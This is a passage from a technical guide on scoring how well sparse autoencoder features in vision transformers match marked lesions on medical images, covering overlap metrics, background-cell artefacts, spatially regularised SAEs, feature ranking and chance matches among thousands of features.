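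Hit rates have a similar problem if they use the centre of the peak cell. When a nodule is placed at random within the correct cell, the cell's centre falls inside the nodule's 4.4-pixel box only about 7% of the time. For lesions smaller than a cell, it makes more sense to count a hit whenever the peak cell touches the reference region.

The other ceiling comes from a cutoff that fixes the size of the region. For a map region of area *a* and a lesion of area *b*,

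$$\text{maximum IoU}=\frac{\min(a,b)}{\max(a,b)}$$

If the region always covers 5% of the image and the lesion covers 1%, the IoU can't exceed 0.20, even when the region contains the whole lesion. A lesion that covers 5% could score 1, and one that covers 20% could score at most 0.25. For the 20-pixel nodule, the maximum is below 0.01. The average score therefore depends on how closely the lesions' sizes match the chosen percentage.

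The researcher can calculate the ceiling for every lesion and report the average ceiling next to the average IoU, because an IoU of 0.15 is good if the ceiling is 0.20 but poor if the ceiling is 0.90.

### Global information in background cells

A vision transformer may store information about the whole image in some cells. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found this in DINOv2 by examining the norm, or length, of each cell's output vector. In the largest version of the model, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. The long vectors first stood out around layer 15 of 40. They appeared at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in plain background.

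Darcet and colleagues tested what these vectors contained by training linear models to predict information from one vector at a time. The models identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary vector, but only 22.8% of the time from a long one. The long vectors were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but they were much better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 17.1% with a single ordinary vector and 79.1% with a long one. The researchers concluded that the model learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their cells to hold information about the whole image.

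Chest X-rays have many such patches, for example in the black margins beside the body, and a cardiomegaly feature could be active there. On a 14-by-14 grid, 2.37% is four or five cells, which is nearly half of a region made up of the top 5% of cells.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) multiplies each vector by fixed encoder weights, so a vector ten times as long as the others can strongly activate a feature that it matches only slightly. Normalising the vectors before they enter the SAE reduces this problem.

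These experiments used photographs, so researchers have to check whether their medical model does the same. The model's size is a poor guide. Darcet and colleagues found long vectors only in the three largest of six DINOv2 models, but *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports them in small versions of two other models, DeiT3 and OpenCLIP. The base version of OpenCLIP had about as many as, or more than, the much larger "huge" version.

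The researcher should plot the norms of the cells' vectors at the layer the SAE was trained on and look for a separate group of very long vectors. An attention map, which shows how much the class token attends to each cell, can't replace this check. In the large version of DINOv2, Baxevanakis and colleagues saw strong artefacts in the attention map at cells whose vectors had ordinary norms. For some of their tests, they treated the longest 2% of vectors as outliers, but that method finds outliers in any model, even if no separate group exists.

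Darcet and colleagues removed the long vectors by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and give the model another place to store global information. With registers, an object-discovery method that uses DINOv2's patch vectors scored 55.4 on one photograph dataset, up from 35.3. With OpenCLIP, the score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, so removing the long vectors doesn't always make a model's patch vectors better for locating objects.

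Few researchers can retrain a finished medical model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by tracing the long vectors to a small set of neurons and moving their effect into an extra token added when the model runs. The modified models performed comparably to models trained with registers. The alignment check then applies to the modified model, so the researcher has to confirm that its diagnoses haven't changed. A simpler option is to leave the cells with long vectors out of the map and report the score with and without them.

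Wittenmayer and colleagues had a related problem with CLIP, whose patch vectors are noisy. Before training the SAE, they smoothed each vector by averaging it with those of similar patches, measuring similarity with DINO, a model trained on photographs. This may be risky for X-rays, because if DINO rates a nodule's patch as similar to patches of ordinary lung, the averaging could remove the nodule from the SAE's input.

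### Findings broken into scattered pieces

Feature splitting can leave many holes in a feature's map where other features are active instead. In October 2026, Mencattini and colleagues attributed part of this problem to the standard loss for training SAEs, which sums a separate term for each patch. Shuffling an image's patch vectors would leave the total unchanged, so the loss does not favor features that cover a connected area over ones that cover scattered pieces.

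This wrongly treats neighbouring patches as independent. Mencattini and colleagues showed that a patch's neighbours predict its activation vector better than the same number of random patches from the same image do.

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides the features into two groups. At each cell *i*, a smooth code *s* describes content shared with the surroundings, and a local code *r* describes what is particular to that cell. The encoder estimates *s* from the 12 surrounding cells, without using the cell's own vector, and then encodes whatever *s* fails to explain as *r*. The training loss gains an extra term:

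$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2+\kappa\sum_i\lVert r_i\rVert^2-\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here (*i*, *j*) runs over all pairs of neighbouring cells, μ sets the strength of the term, and κ is a constant large enough to keep the part with *r* from becoming negative. The loss rises when neighbouring cells have different smooth codes and falls when they have different local codes.

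Suppose a smooth feature has an activation of 1 in the eight outer cells of a 3-by-3 block and 0 in the middle cell and around the block. If only cells that share an edge count as neighbours, 16 neighbouring pairs have different activations. Setting the middle cell to 1 reduces this to 12, which lowers the smoothness penalty. In a standard SAE, the same change has no such benefit and increases the sparsity penalty.

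Mencattini and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with known concepts, running 300 matched comparisons for each of four SAE types. Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better in every comparison for two types, in 98.7% for a third and in 85.7% for the standard ReLU type.

They then used DINOv2's activations on ADE20K, a dataset of photographs with a label for every pixel. For each class, such as "ceiling", they found the feature whose active cells best matched the labelled cells, measured by F1. They divided its F1 by that of a linear classifier trained on the same activations. The table gives the results for a type of SAE that keeps the 16 largest activations at each cell.

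| | Standard SAE | Spatial-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the best feature, as a percentage of the classifier's | 57.5 | 65.4 |
| Region coherence: how much more similar the codes are within a labelled region than between regions | 15.5 | 25.9 |
| Variance explained (%) | 70.4 | 52.4 |

The F1 gain held for all four types of SAE. It also held on a second photograph dataset without further tuning, where it ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 points. The F1 score used only images that contained the class, so it doesn't count false alarms in images without it.

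A smoother map can be less accurate. When Mencattini and colleagues raised μ from 0.01 to 0.1, region coherence rose by a median of 16 points while F1 fell by 43. A researcher judging the maps by eye might well have preferred the less accurate ones.

Nobody has yet reported results for Spatial-SAE on medical images, and its main drawback is that it loses fine detail. The standard SAE explained more variance than Spatial-SAE, by 0.11 for the broadest spatial patterns and 0.37 for the finest. This loss matters little for ceilings and lawns, but a cluster of tiny calcifications on a mammogram is mostly fine detail. The version in the table also assigns only 2 of the 16 active features at each cell to the local code. Spatial-SAE is therefore more promising for large findings such as effusions than for calcifications.

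Using fewer active features may also help. With the standard SAE in the same experiments, F1 fell from 58.0% with 8 active features per cell to 48.0% with 256, while the variance explained rose from 61.1% to 91.2%. Bouzid and colleagues chose 256 active features for MAIRA-2 largely because it reconstructed the activations best. The models are too different to compare directly, but there is good reason to try far fewer than 256 when training an SAE for alignment checks.

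With an existing SAE, the researcher can look for fragmentation by combining features. If an effusion covers 12 cells, and one feature is active only in five of them and another only in four others, their separate IoUs are 0.42 and 0.33, but their combined region has an IoU of 0.75. The researcher has to choose such pairs on images not used for scoring, because among thousands of features some pair will match almost any region by chance.

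## Scoring the overlap

Once the activation map and the reference region are on the same grid, the researcher can compare them by counting cells. Let *N* be the total number of cells, *a* the number in which the feature is active, *b* the number inside the reference region, and *s* the number that are both active and inside the region. Of the nine common scores, five are ratios of these counts, and the other four also depend on activation strength.

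| Score | How to calculate it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | *s* / (*a* + *b* − *s*) | How closely do the map and the region coincide? |
| Dice, also called F1 | 2*s* / (*a* + *b*) | The same question, on a more generous scale |
| Precision | *s* / *a* | How much of the feature's activity is on the finding? |
| Recall | *s* / *b* | How much of the finding does the feature cover? |
| Enrichment | (*s* / *a*) ÷ (*b* / *N*) | How much more of the activity is on the finding than its area would predict? |
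| Hit rate | Findings with the map's peak inside the region, divided by all findings | Is the strongest activation on the finding? |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | Precision averaged over all cutoffs, weighted by the gain in recall | Do the highest activations pick out the finding without many false alarms? |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUROC) | Probability that a random cell on the finding has a higher activation than a random cell elsewhere | Do cells on the finding rank above the others? |
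| Mean average precision | The AUPRC calculation with whole lesions instead of cells, averaged over types of finding | How many separate lesions does the feature find, and with how many false alarms? |

### One image with a lesion and nine without

Suppose an image has 1,000 cells and a lesion covers 50 of them. The feature is also active in 50 cells, 20 of which are inside the lesion. Precision and recall are both 20/50 = 0.40. The two regions together cover 80 cells, so the IoU is 20/80 = 0.25, and Dice is 40/100 = 0.40. The lesion takes up 5% of the image but contains 40% of the active cells, an enrichment of 8.

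Dice always equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so there is no reason to report both. If one paper reports Dice and another reports IoU, a reader has to convert one score to compare them. For example, a Dice of 0.40 is the same result as an IoU of 0.25.

Precision and recall can distinguish between maps that have the same IoU. If a lesion covers 50 cells, a feature active in only five cells, all of them on the lesion, has an IoU of 0.10. So does a feature active in 500 cells that include the whole lesion. But the small map has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10, while the large map has a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1.00. The small map might follow part of the lesion, such as its edge, while the large one covers half the image.

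If we add nine normal images of the same size and pool the cells of all ten images before calculating the scores, the scores depend on how active the feature is in the normal images.

| | Lesion image alone | With nine normal images, feature active in 50 cells of each | With nine normal images, feature inactive on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.40 | 20/500 = 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
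| IoU | 0.25 | 20/530 = 0.038 | 0.25 |
| Enrichment | 8 | 8 | 80 |

The feature in the middle column is as active on normal images as on the image with the lesion. When normal images are included in the score, its precision falls by a factor of ten and its IoU by a factor of nearly seven. Its recall can't change because normal images have no lesion cells.

Enrichment stays at 8 because the lesion's shares of the activity and of the total area both fall tenfold, to 4% and 0.5%. An enrichment of 8 means little unless the reader knows which images were included. The highest possible value is *N*/*b*, which is 20 for the lesion image alone and 200 for all ten images, so 8 is a much weaker result on the larger set. A researcher who calculates enrichment only on images with the finding would report 8 for both features.

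Enrichment doesn't need a cutoff. Instead of counting active cells, the researcher can add up the activations inside the region and divide by the sum over the whole image. The result also depends on the reference area. A feature that is active anywhere in the lungs looks enriched when the comparison includes the black margins of an X-ray, and comparing only within the organ removes this effect.

### Averaging over images

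*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calculates an IoU for each image and averages the results. The table above pools the cells instead. The two methods can give very different numbers for the same maps.

Suppose a feature perfectly matches a 200-cell effusion in one image but is inactive in another image that contains a four-cell nodule. The average IoU is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50, but the pooled IoU is 200/204 = 0.98 because the nodule adds so few cells to the total. Pooling therefore favours features that do well on large findings, while averaging gives a small lesion as much weight as a large one. When a finding varies greatly in size, it is better to report separate scores for small and large lesions.

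Averaging is also a problem on normal images, where the IoU is zero if the feature is active anywhere and undefined (0/0) if it is inactive everywhere. Some software replaces the undefined value with 1, which credits the feature for being correctly inactive but would also give a feature that is never active an average IoU of 0.90 on the ten images above.

Leaving out the normal images avoids the undefined values, and many published overlap scores are calculated this way. But it also gives the two features in the table identical scores, even though only one of them distinguishes images with a lesion from images without one. Researchers who average the IoU over positive images should also report how often the feature was active on normal images at the same cutoff.

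Pooling over all images also makes the score depend on how many normal images the researcher includes. With 99 normal images instead of nine, the precision of the always-active feature would fall from 0.04 to 0.004, although the feature hasn't changed. Precision and pooled IoU are therefore only comparable between datasets with a similar mix of normal and abnormal images.

### Scores without a cutoff

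All the count-based scores depend on the cutoff that separates active from inactive cells. AUPRC avoids a single choice by using every possible cutoff, from the highest activation down to the lowest. If $P_k$ and $R_k$ are the precision and recall at the *k*-th cutoff,

$$\text{AUPRC}=\sum_k (R_k-R_{k-1})\,P_k,\qquad R_0=0$$

Suppose that 10 of the 50 active cells in the image with the lesion are strongly active and the other 40 are weakly active. If all 10 strong cells are on the lesion, the highest cutoff gives a recall of 0.20 and a precision of 1.00. Including the weak cells makes recall and precision both 0.40. Adding the inactive cells raises recall to 1, but precision falls to 0.05, the lesion's share of the image. The AUPRC is 0.20 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.31.

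If the 10 strong cells are all outside the lesion instead, the AUPRC is only 0.19. The IoU with a cutoff at zero is 0.25 in both cases, so it does not distinguish a feature that is strongest on the lesion from one that is strongest elsewhere.

A feature with random activations has an AUPRC about equal to the fraction of cells that contain the finding. This chance level is 0.05 for the single image and 0.005 for all ten, so an AUPRC of 0.10 could be modest for the single image but strong for all ten. A paper that reports AUPRC should also report the chance level.

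AUROC also covers all cutoffs, and its chance level is always 0.5, which makes it look easier to compare. Ties count as half. When a map has only two values, active and inactive, AUROC simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12\left(\frac{s}{b}+\frac{N-a-b+s}{N-b}\right)$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of cells outside the finding where the feature is inactive. When lesions are small, that share is close to 1 for any feature that is inactive in most of the image, which includes nearly all SAE features.

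For example, if a lesion covers five of 1,000 cells (0.5%) and the map covers 50 (5%), including the whole lesion, recall is 1. The feature is inactive in 950 of the 995 cells outside the lesion, or 95.5%, so the AUROC is about 0.98, close to perfect. But the map is ten times as large as the lesion, so the IoU and AUPRC are both 0.10.

AUROC is just as insensitive to false alarms on normal images. The feature with 50 active cells has an AUROC of 0.68 on the lesion image alone and 0.68 with the nine normal images added, even though it is active on all of them. If it were inactive on the normal images, the AUROC would be 0.70, only 0.02 higher.

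### One peak or one lesion at a time

The hit rate ignores the extent of the map altogether. For *n* images with a reference region, where $R_j$ is the region in image *j*,

$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the peak of map } j \text{ lies in } R_j\big]$$

Checking only whether the feature's peak falls inside the marked region suits small lesions, since IoU is bound to be low when a lesion is smaller than a cell of the feature map. The hit rate expected by chance is the average share of the image that the region covers, which can be high for an enlarged heart. If an image has two lesions, the single peak can only be in one of them. The researcher then has to count a hit when the peak falls in either lesion, or accept that even a perfect feature can't reach a score of 1.

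A feature can have a high hit rate and a low IoU. Zhang and colleagues tested six saliency methods on eight datasets. With the ResNet-18 image classifier, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.85 depending on the method. Grad-CAM maps on X-rays of luggage had a mean IoU of 0.12 and a hit rate of 0.70, so the peak was usually inside the box around the prohibited item even though the map as a whole matched the box poorly.

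On photographs of everyday objects, Grad-CAM had the opposite pattern, with a mean IoU of 0.50 and a hit rate of 0.22. This combination is odd because precision can't be lower than IoU. On average, at least half of each map's active area was therefore on the object, and a pixel chosen at random from that area would have hit the object more often than the peak did. Either the peaks were systematically misplaced or one of the figures is unreliable.

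Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a hit rate to SAE features. They took language-model SAEs whose features were already labelled and trained a connecting layer to map image patches into the same space. For each photograph, they recorded the three most active features at every layer. They used a language model to remove features whose labels didn't name an object in the picture, then checked whether each remaining feature's most active patch was inside the object's box.

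The hit rate depended heavily on the image model. With the smallest of their language models, it was 0.927 for DINOv2, 0.702 for I-JEPA (which learns by predicting hidden parts of images) and 0.201 for CLIP. In one picture, CLIP's "cat" feature peaked on a patch that contained no part of the cat. Kravets and colleagues suggest that CLIP loses local detail because it is trained only to match whole images to whole captions. CLIP did better with larger language models but stayed well below DINOv2. These were everyday photographs, but the same could happen in medical models that learn from pairs of scans and reports. A low hit rate in such a model might mean that its patches hold information about other parts of the scan, rather than that the feature is mislabeled.

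Mean average precision comes from object detection and counts lesions instead of cells. The researcher joins neighbouring active cells into patches and ranks all patches in the dataset by peak activation. A patch is correct if its IoU with a lesion exceeds a chosen value, often 0.5, and no higher-ranked patch has already matched that lesion. Every other patch is a false alarm, including any on a normal image.

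Suppose the test images contain four lesions and the feature produces five patches. Ranked from strongest to weakest activation, the patches are correct, wrong, correct, correct and wrong. Precision at the three correct patches is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4. The missed lesion contributes zero, so the average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.60. Mean average precision is the average of this number over several types of finding, so a test of one feature against one finding has only an average precision.

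This score suits findings that often occur several times in one image, such as nodules or calcifications, but it penalizes fragmented maps heavily. If a feature covers an effusion perfectly but in three equal pieces that don't touch, each piece has an IoU of 0.33, which counts as three false alarms and a missed lesion. On a coarse grid, many small lesions can't reach an IoU of 0.5, so the researcher has to lower the matching threshold or use the hit rate instead.

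### Network Dissection

Researchers have used overlap scores to label features since at least 2017. For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) collected images in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, including objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. They then tested each channel of an image classifier against every concept.

1. Record the channel's activation at every position in every image, and set its cutoff so that it is exceeded at 0.5% of these positions.
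2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image by bilinear upsampling, and keep the area above the cutoff.
3. Add up the shared area over the images, add up the combined area, and divide the first sum by the second to get a pooled IoU.
4. Call the channel a detector of the concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, keep the one with the highest IoU.

The sums in step 3 covered every image with a label of the same category. For "cat", this meant all images with labelled objects, even those without a cat. A channel that was also active on dogs therefore had a lower IoU for "cat".

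If a concept and a channel's active regions each cover 0.5% of the total area, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8% of the active area is on the concept. Two unrelated regions of this size would have an IoU of about 0.0025, so the 0.04 threshold requires roughly 15 times as much activity on the concept as chance would produce. Meeting it is good evidence that the channel responds preferentially to the concept, but poor evidence that it detects nothing else.

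*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the IoU threshold of 0.04 as low and unexplained. It notes that the best example channels shown by Bau and colleagues reach an IoU of only about 0.30, and that even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of channels exceed the threshold for any concept. It also objects that the method doesn't show whether removing a channel would affect how the network handles the concept.

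Bau and colleagues defended the threshold by noting that other values changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They also replaced the 256 channels of one layer with random mixtures of those channels that lost no information. A network using the mixtures could classify images just as well, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This drop is hard to explain if the matches were luck, because chance matches should have been about as common among the mixtures.

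Human raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 images with the most active areas highlighted and judged whether the label described most of those areas. For the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels, partly because the dataset had few suitable names for simple patterns.

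*Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applied the method to chest X-rays. It started from the premise that saliency methods show only how important each region is for a prediction, not what the model's behaviour means.

On chest X-rays, the IoU can depend heavily on which images are included in step 3. The rule that Bau and colleagues used leaves out images with no label in the concept's category, so if all findings form one category, it leaves out every normal X-ray. For the always-active feature in the worked example, the IoU is 0.25 on the lesion image alone, about six times the threshold, and 0.038 with nine normal images included, just below the threshold. Under this rule, a channel that is active over the same part of the chest in every patient could therefore count as a detector of a finding.

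### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scores that researchers use to judge whether a feature matches a concept. They paired neurons with the concepts that best described them, then deliberately spoiled the concept labels and checked whether each score fell. In the *missing-labels test*, they removed half of the concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. In the *extra-labels test*, they added random labels until there were twice as many, which makes it too broad. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons in each test, both for real neurons from vision and language models and for simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

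Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the opposite way from this section. They treat the annotation as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so their "recall" is the share of active inputs that have the concept. In an overlap check, the feature is the prediction and the annotation is the target, so this same share is precision. Their AUROC and AUPRC are reversed in the same way, and they call the versions defined above "inverse AUC" and "inverse AUPRC". The table lists this section's names first and gives the results for real neurons.

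| Score | Name in Oikarinen and colleagues | Neurons whose score fell with half the labels removed | Neurons whose score fell with the labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Dice | F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Correlation | Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Precision | Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fails on extra labels |
| Recall | Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails on missing labels |
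| AUROC | Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails on missing labels |
| AUPRC | Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |

Five of the 18 scores passed every test: IoU, Dice, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, and AUPRC computed in the direction the paper uses. Overlap checks compute AUPRC in the opposite direction, and that version is borderline only because it failed for simulated neurons that were active on half of all inputs. This failure hardly matters here because no lesion covers half of all cells.

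Most of the other scores failed because concepts are usually rare. When a simulated neuron was active on about half of the inputs, removing half the labels lowered the AUROC (the paper's inverse AUC) by 0.17. When it was active on one input in 1,000, the AUROC fell by only 0.0003. The example of the small lesion inside a large map had the same weakness, since the many correctly inactive cells outweighed everything else.

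Enrichment and the hit rate were not among the 18, but each would fail one of the tests on a perfect feature. Enrichment would fail the missing-labels test because removing half the labels halves both the share of activity inside the region and the region's share of the area, so the score stays the same. Doubling the labels leaves the peak inside the region, so the hit rate would not drop as the extra-labels test requires.

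#### Why the strongest examples are not enough

A common way to check a label is to show people the images that activate a feature most and ask whether the label fits. Network Dissection used this check. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that it amounts to measuring only precision, which had the worst possible result in the extra-labels test. Labels added to inactive inputs can't change the score because nobody looks at those inputs.

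They give the example of a neuron that is active on two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both fit all three active pictures, so both score 1 on those pictures alone. IoU also counts the animals the neuron was inactive on, so it is 1 for "pet" but 0.5 for "animal". In mammography, the top 20 patches for a feature might all contain a mass with spikes radiating from it. "Mass" would then fit all 20 patches, even if the feature were inactive on every smooth-edged mass in the dataset.

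Adding some random images doesn't fully solve the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested correlation on samples in which half the inputs came from the top 0.2% of activations and the other half were random. Extra labels then lowered the score for only 60% of neurons, compared with 99.9% when all inputs counted equally. Researchers can still use such samples to save annotation time if they weight the inputs to undo the oversampling. A test set needs the same weighting if the researcher selected X-rays so that half have the finding.

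#### What the tests leave open

Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, because the spoiled labels were random, whereas a wrong label in practice is usually a related concept. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on photographs with real categories, for instance replacing a class label with the next broader one, and the scores that had passed before passed again. However, a feature that responds to the heart in general will still match the cardiomegaly region on every positive image, whichever score the researcher uses.

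Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on neurons with known meanings, mostly output neurons that each stand for one class. They measured how reliably each score ranked the right concept above wrong ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, IoU and Dice at 0.81, AUROC at 0.76, AUPRC at 0.69 and precision at 0.67. Scores that need a cutoff may lose information, and a single cutoff rarely suits all neurons. But output neurons could differ from features inside a network, and Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on this ranking.

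Adding a constant to every activation changes cosine similarity, which rules it out for most network channels. When the researchers added 1 to every activation, its result in this comparison fell from 0.90 to 0.04 on a set of neurons for bird attributes, and no other score changed. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the averages first. To check overlap, a researcher gives each cell a 1 inside the region and a 0 outside, then correlates these values with the activations over all cells. In the worked example, the correlation is 0.37 for the lesion image, 0.11 when the feature is equally active on nine normal images, and 0.40 when it is inactive on them.

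A score that passes the missing-labels test also falls when the dataset's labels are incomplete, so the unmarked benign calcifications in VinDr-Mammo lower a calcification feature's IoU and precision. Recall is unaffected because it is computed only inside the marked boxes. Oikarinen and colleagues make a similar point about concept labels from image generators, where many pictures contain the concept without having the label. A score that ignores missing labels is useful for such datasets, but only alongside one that counts false alarms.

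### Which scores to report

Researchers should report precision and recall first, calculated on cells pooled from held-out images with and without the finding. Together, they show whether a feature's map is too large, too small or in the wrong place. The pooled IoU summarises them in one number and allows comparison with other work. All three need a cutoff set using other images, and the paper should state the ratio of normal images to images with the finding.

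Correlation or AUPRC shows whether the result depends on that cutoff. AUPRC is more common, but correlation did better in both parts of Oikarinen and colleagues' study. The hit rate is more informative than IoU for findings that are often smaller than a grid cell, and average precision per lesion is worth the extra work for findings that occur in groups. Enrichment is useful for comparing findings of different sizes if the researcher states which area and images were used to calculate it. Researchers can leave out AUROC for small lesions.

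The share of active cells on normal images belongs in the same table, next to the share on images with the finding. With nine normal images per lesion, the always-active feature would have a recall of 0.40, a precision of 0.04 and an IoU of 0.038, with 5% of cells active on each kind of image. The equal percentages make the problem obvious, whereas an average IoU of 0.25 on positive images would hide it.

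## Choosing which features to test and allowing for luck

Nakka's SAE for mammograms has 16,384 features, too many for anyone to inspect every activation map, so researchers rank the features for a finding and compare only the highest-ranked ones with the reference regions. A poor ranking rule can leave out the one feature that responds to the finding. Even with a good rule, some of the thousands of features searched will match the regions by luck.

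### Ranking rules

Nakka ranked features by their mean activation across all cells of all training images with the finding. A researcher could instead rank them by that mean minus the mean on images without the finding, by how well they distinguish images with the finding from those without it, or by how much the model's output depends on them.

Suppose an SAE on a 14-by-14 grid has these three features:

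- A background feature has an activation of 0.5 in every cell of every mammogram.
- A tissue feature has an activation of 1 in 80 cells of a dense breast and in 40 cells of a fatty one. Half of the breasts with a mass are dense, compared with a fifth of the others.
- A mass feature has an activation of 3 in four cells. It is active on 80% of the images with a mass and 5% of the others.

| Feature | Mean with a mass | Mean without | Difference | AUROC for telling the images apart |
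|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tissue | 0.306 | 0.245 | 0.061 | 0.65 |
| Mass | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.88 |

Mean activation ranks the background feature first because it is always on. One of Nakka's highest-ranked calcification features was of this kind. The difference removes the background feature but ranks the tissue feature first, because a small change over many cells adds up to more than a strong response in four cells. Only the AUROC, calculated here from each image's average activation, ranks the mass feature first.

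The difference was also among the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues tested. It failed their test because it fell for only 60% of real neurons when they removed half of a concept's labels. The difference also depends on a feature's scale, so doubling all of a feature's activations doubles it. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the feature's activations removes this dependence.

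For small findings, it helps to use each image's highest cell value instead of its average. The mean on positive images is then 2.4 for the mass feature, 1 for the tissue feature and 0.5 for the background feature. However, one stray cell then counts as much as a whole lesion.

Ranking features by how well they separate images with the finding from images without it doesn't use the radiologists' boxes, so the overlap score remains a separate test. But this ranking also favours features that respond to anything that accompanies the finding, so it is only a way to make a shortlist.

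The influence score in *DeepMiner*, for example, ranks features by their contribution to the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared six selection rules on language models by setting the chosen features to zero on held-out prompts. Features chosen by attribution, which estimates each feature's effect on the output, changed the output more than features chosen by correlation, a rank test or the coefficients of a classifier. Researchers looking for features the model uses therefore can't rely on correlation to find the most influential ones.

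A large effect is not evidence that a feature matches the finding. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features with large ablation effects often just rebuild one dominant direction in the activations, and that retraining the SAE with another random seed often produces different ones. A shortcut feature can also have a large effect, and a mass feature can have a small one if another feature carries the same information. For an alignment check, it is better to shortlist features by image-level discrimination and measure their effect on the output later, to test whether the model uses them.

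### Strong, moderate and weak activations

The images that activate a feature most strongly may all show the finding, while its moderate activations come from something else. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a method for naming channels automatically, looked at random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each channel's activations. The names fitted the top 0.1% well, but many images in the wider ranges showed concepts only slightly related to the name.

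Some of this is unavoidable with rare concepts. If 0.2% of the images show a concept, those images can fill at most a fifth of the top 1%, even for a perfect channel. The tail of the ranking therefore has to be judged against how common the concept is.

Weak activations can be much less specific than strong ones. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measured how often neurons labelled with a concept activated on images without it. For "building", 43% of such images from Google activated the neuron at least slightly, 12% passed a 20% threshold, and only 0.2% passed a 60% threshold. Many overlap checks on SAEs count any activation above zero, the threshold at which this neuron was least specific.

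*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) relabelled 100 channels of an image classifier using cutoffs that ranged from the top 0.5% to the top 50% of activations, and concluded that channels may recognise different concepts at different activation levels. In a demonstration in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), images with mid-range activations showed signs of a bias the model was known to have, but images with the highest activations did not.

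A feature's strongest activations can also be the wrong ones. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) shows three photographs in which one feature's activation rises as its overlap with the matching region falls. The feature covers a portion of rice in the first photograph, and rice and part of the table in the second. In the third, where it is most active, it covers the background of a shelf with a colour similar to rice.

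Liao and colleagues therefore choose example images by multiplying the mean activation by the IoU. Their regions come from grouping patches by distance and by the model's own attention, so no person has confirmed them. The product may help with naming a feature because it favours clean examples, but it is unsuitable for testing one because it discards the shelf, the best evidence that the feature isn't specific to rice.

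Suppose a mass feature is active in 10,000 patches of the held-out images. To test it fairly, a researcher can divide those patches into bands by activation strength, draw random patches from each band, and ask a radiologist who can't see the activations what each patch shows.

| Activation | Active patches | Share showing a mass | Patches showing a mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 95% | 95 |
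| Moderate | 900 | 40% | 360 |
| Weak | 9,000 | 5% | 450 |

Only 905 of the 10,000 active patches (9%) show a mass, although the feature would look like an excellent mass feature if the researcher checked only the strong patches. A simple average of the three bands' percentages would give 47%, so the researcher has to weight each band by its number of patches.

The weak band also needs the largest sample because it has 90% of the weight. With 50 patches from each band, the standard error of the 9% estimate is 2.8 percentage points. Increasing the weak sample to 200 reduces it to 1.5. A cutoff that counts only strong and moderate activations would raise precision to 46% but lose half of the patches that show a mass.

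### The best of 16,384 features

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 independent features that have nothing to do with masses. Each has its peak inside the reference region for 20% of lesions by chance. If a researcher tests them all on 50 lesions, the average feature hits 10, but the expected number of features that hit at least 22 is

$$16{,}384\times\sum_{x=22}^{50}\binom{50}{x}\,0.2^{x}\,0.8^{50-x}\approx 1.7$$

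The best feature will therefore typically have a hit rate of about 44%, more than twice the chance rate. On 50 new lesions, it should hit about 10, the number expected by chance.

The more features a researcher tries, the higher the score has to be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. For 50 lesions and a chance rate of 20%, these are the numbers of hits needed to keep the probability of any false success below 5%:

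| Features tried | Hits needed | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32% |
| 10 | 19 | 38% |
| 16,384 | 25 | 50% |

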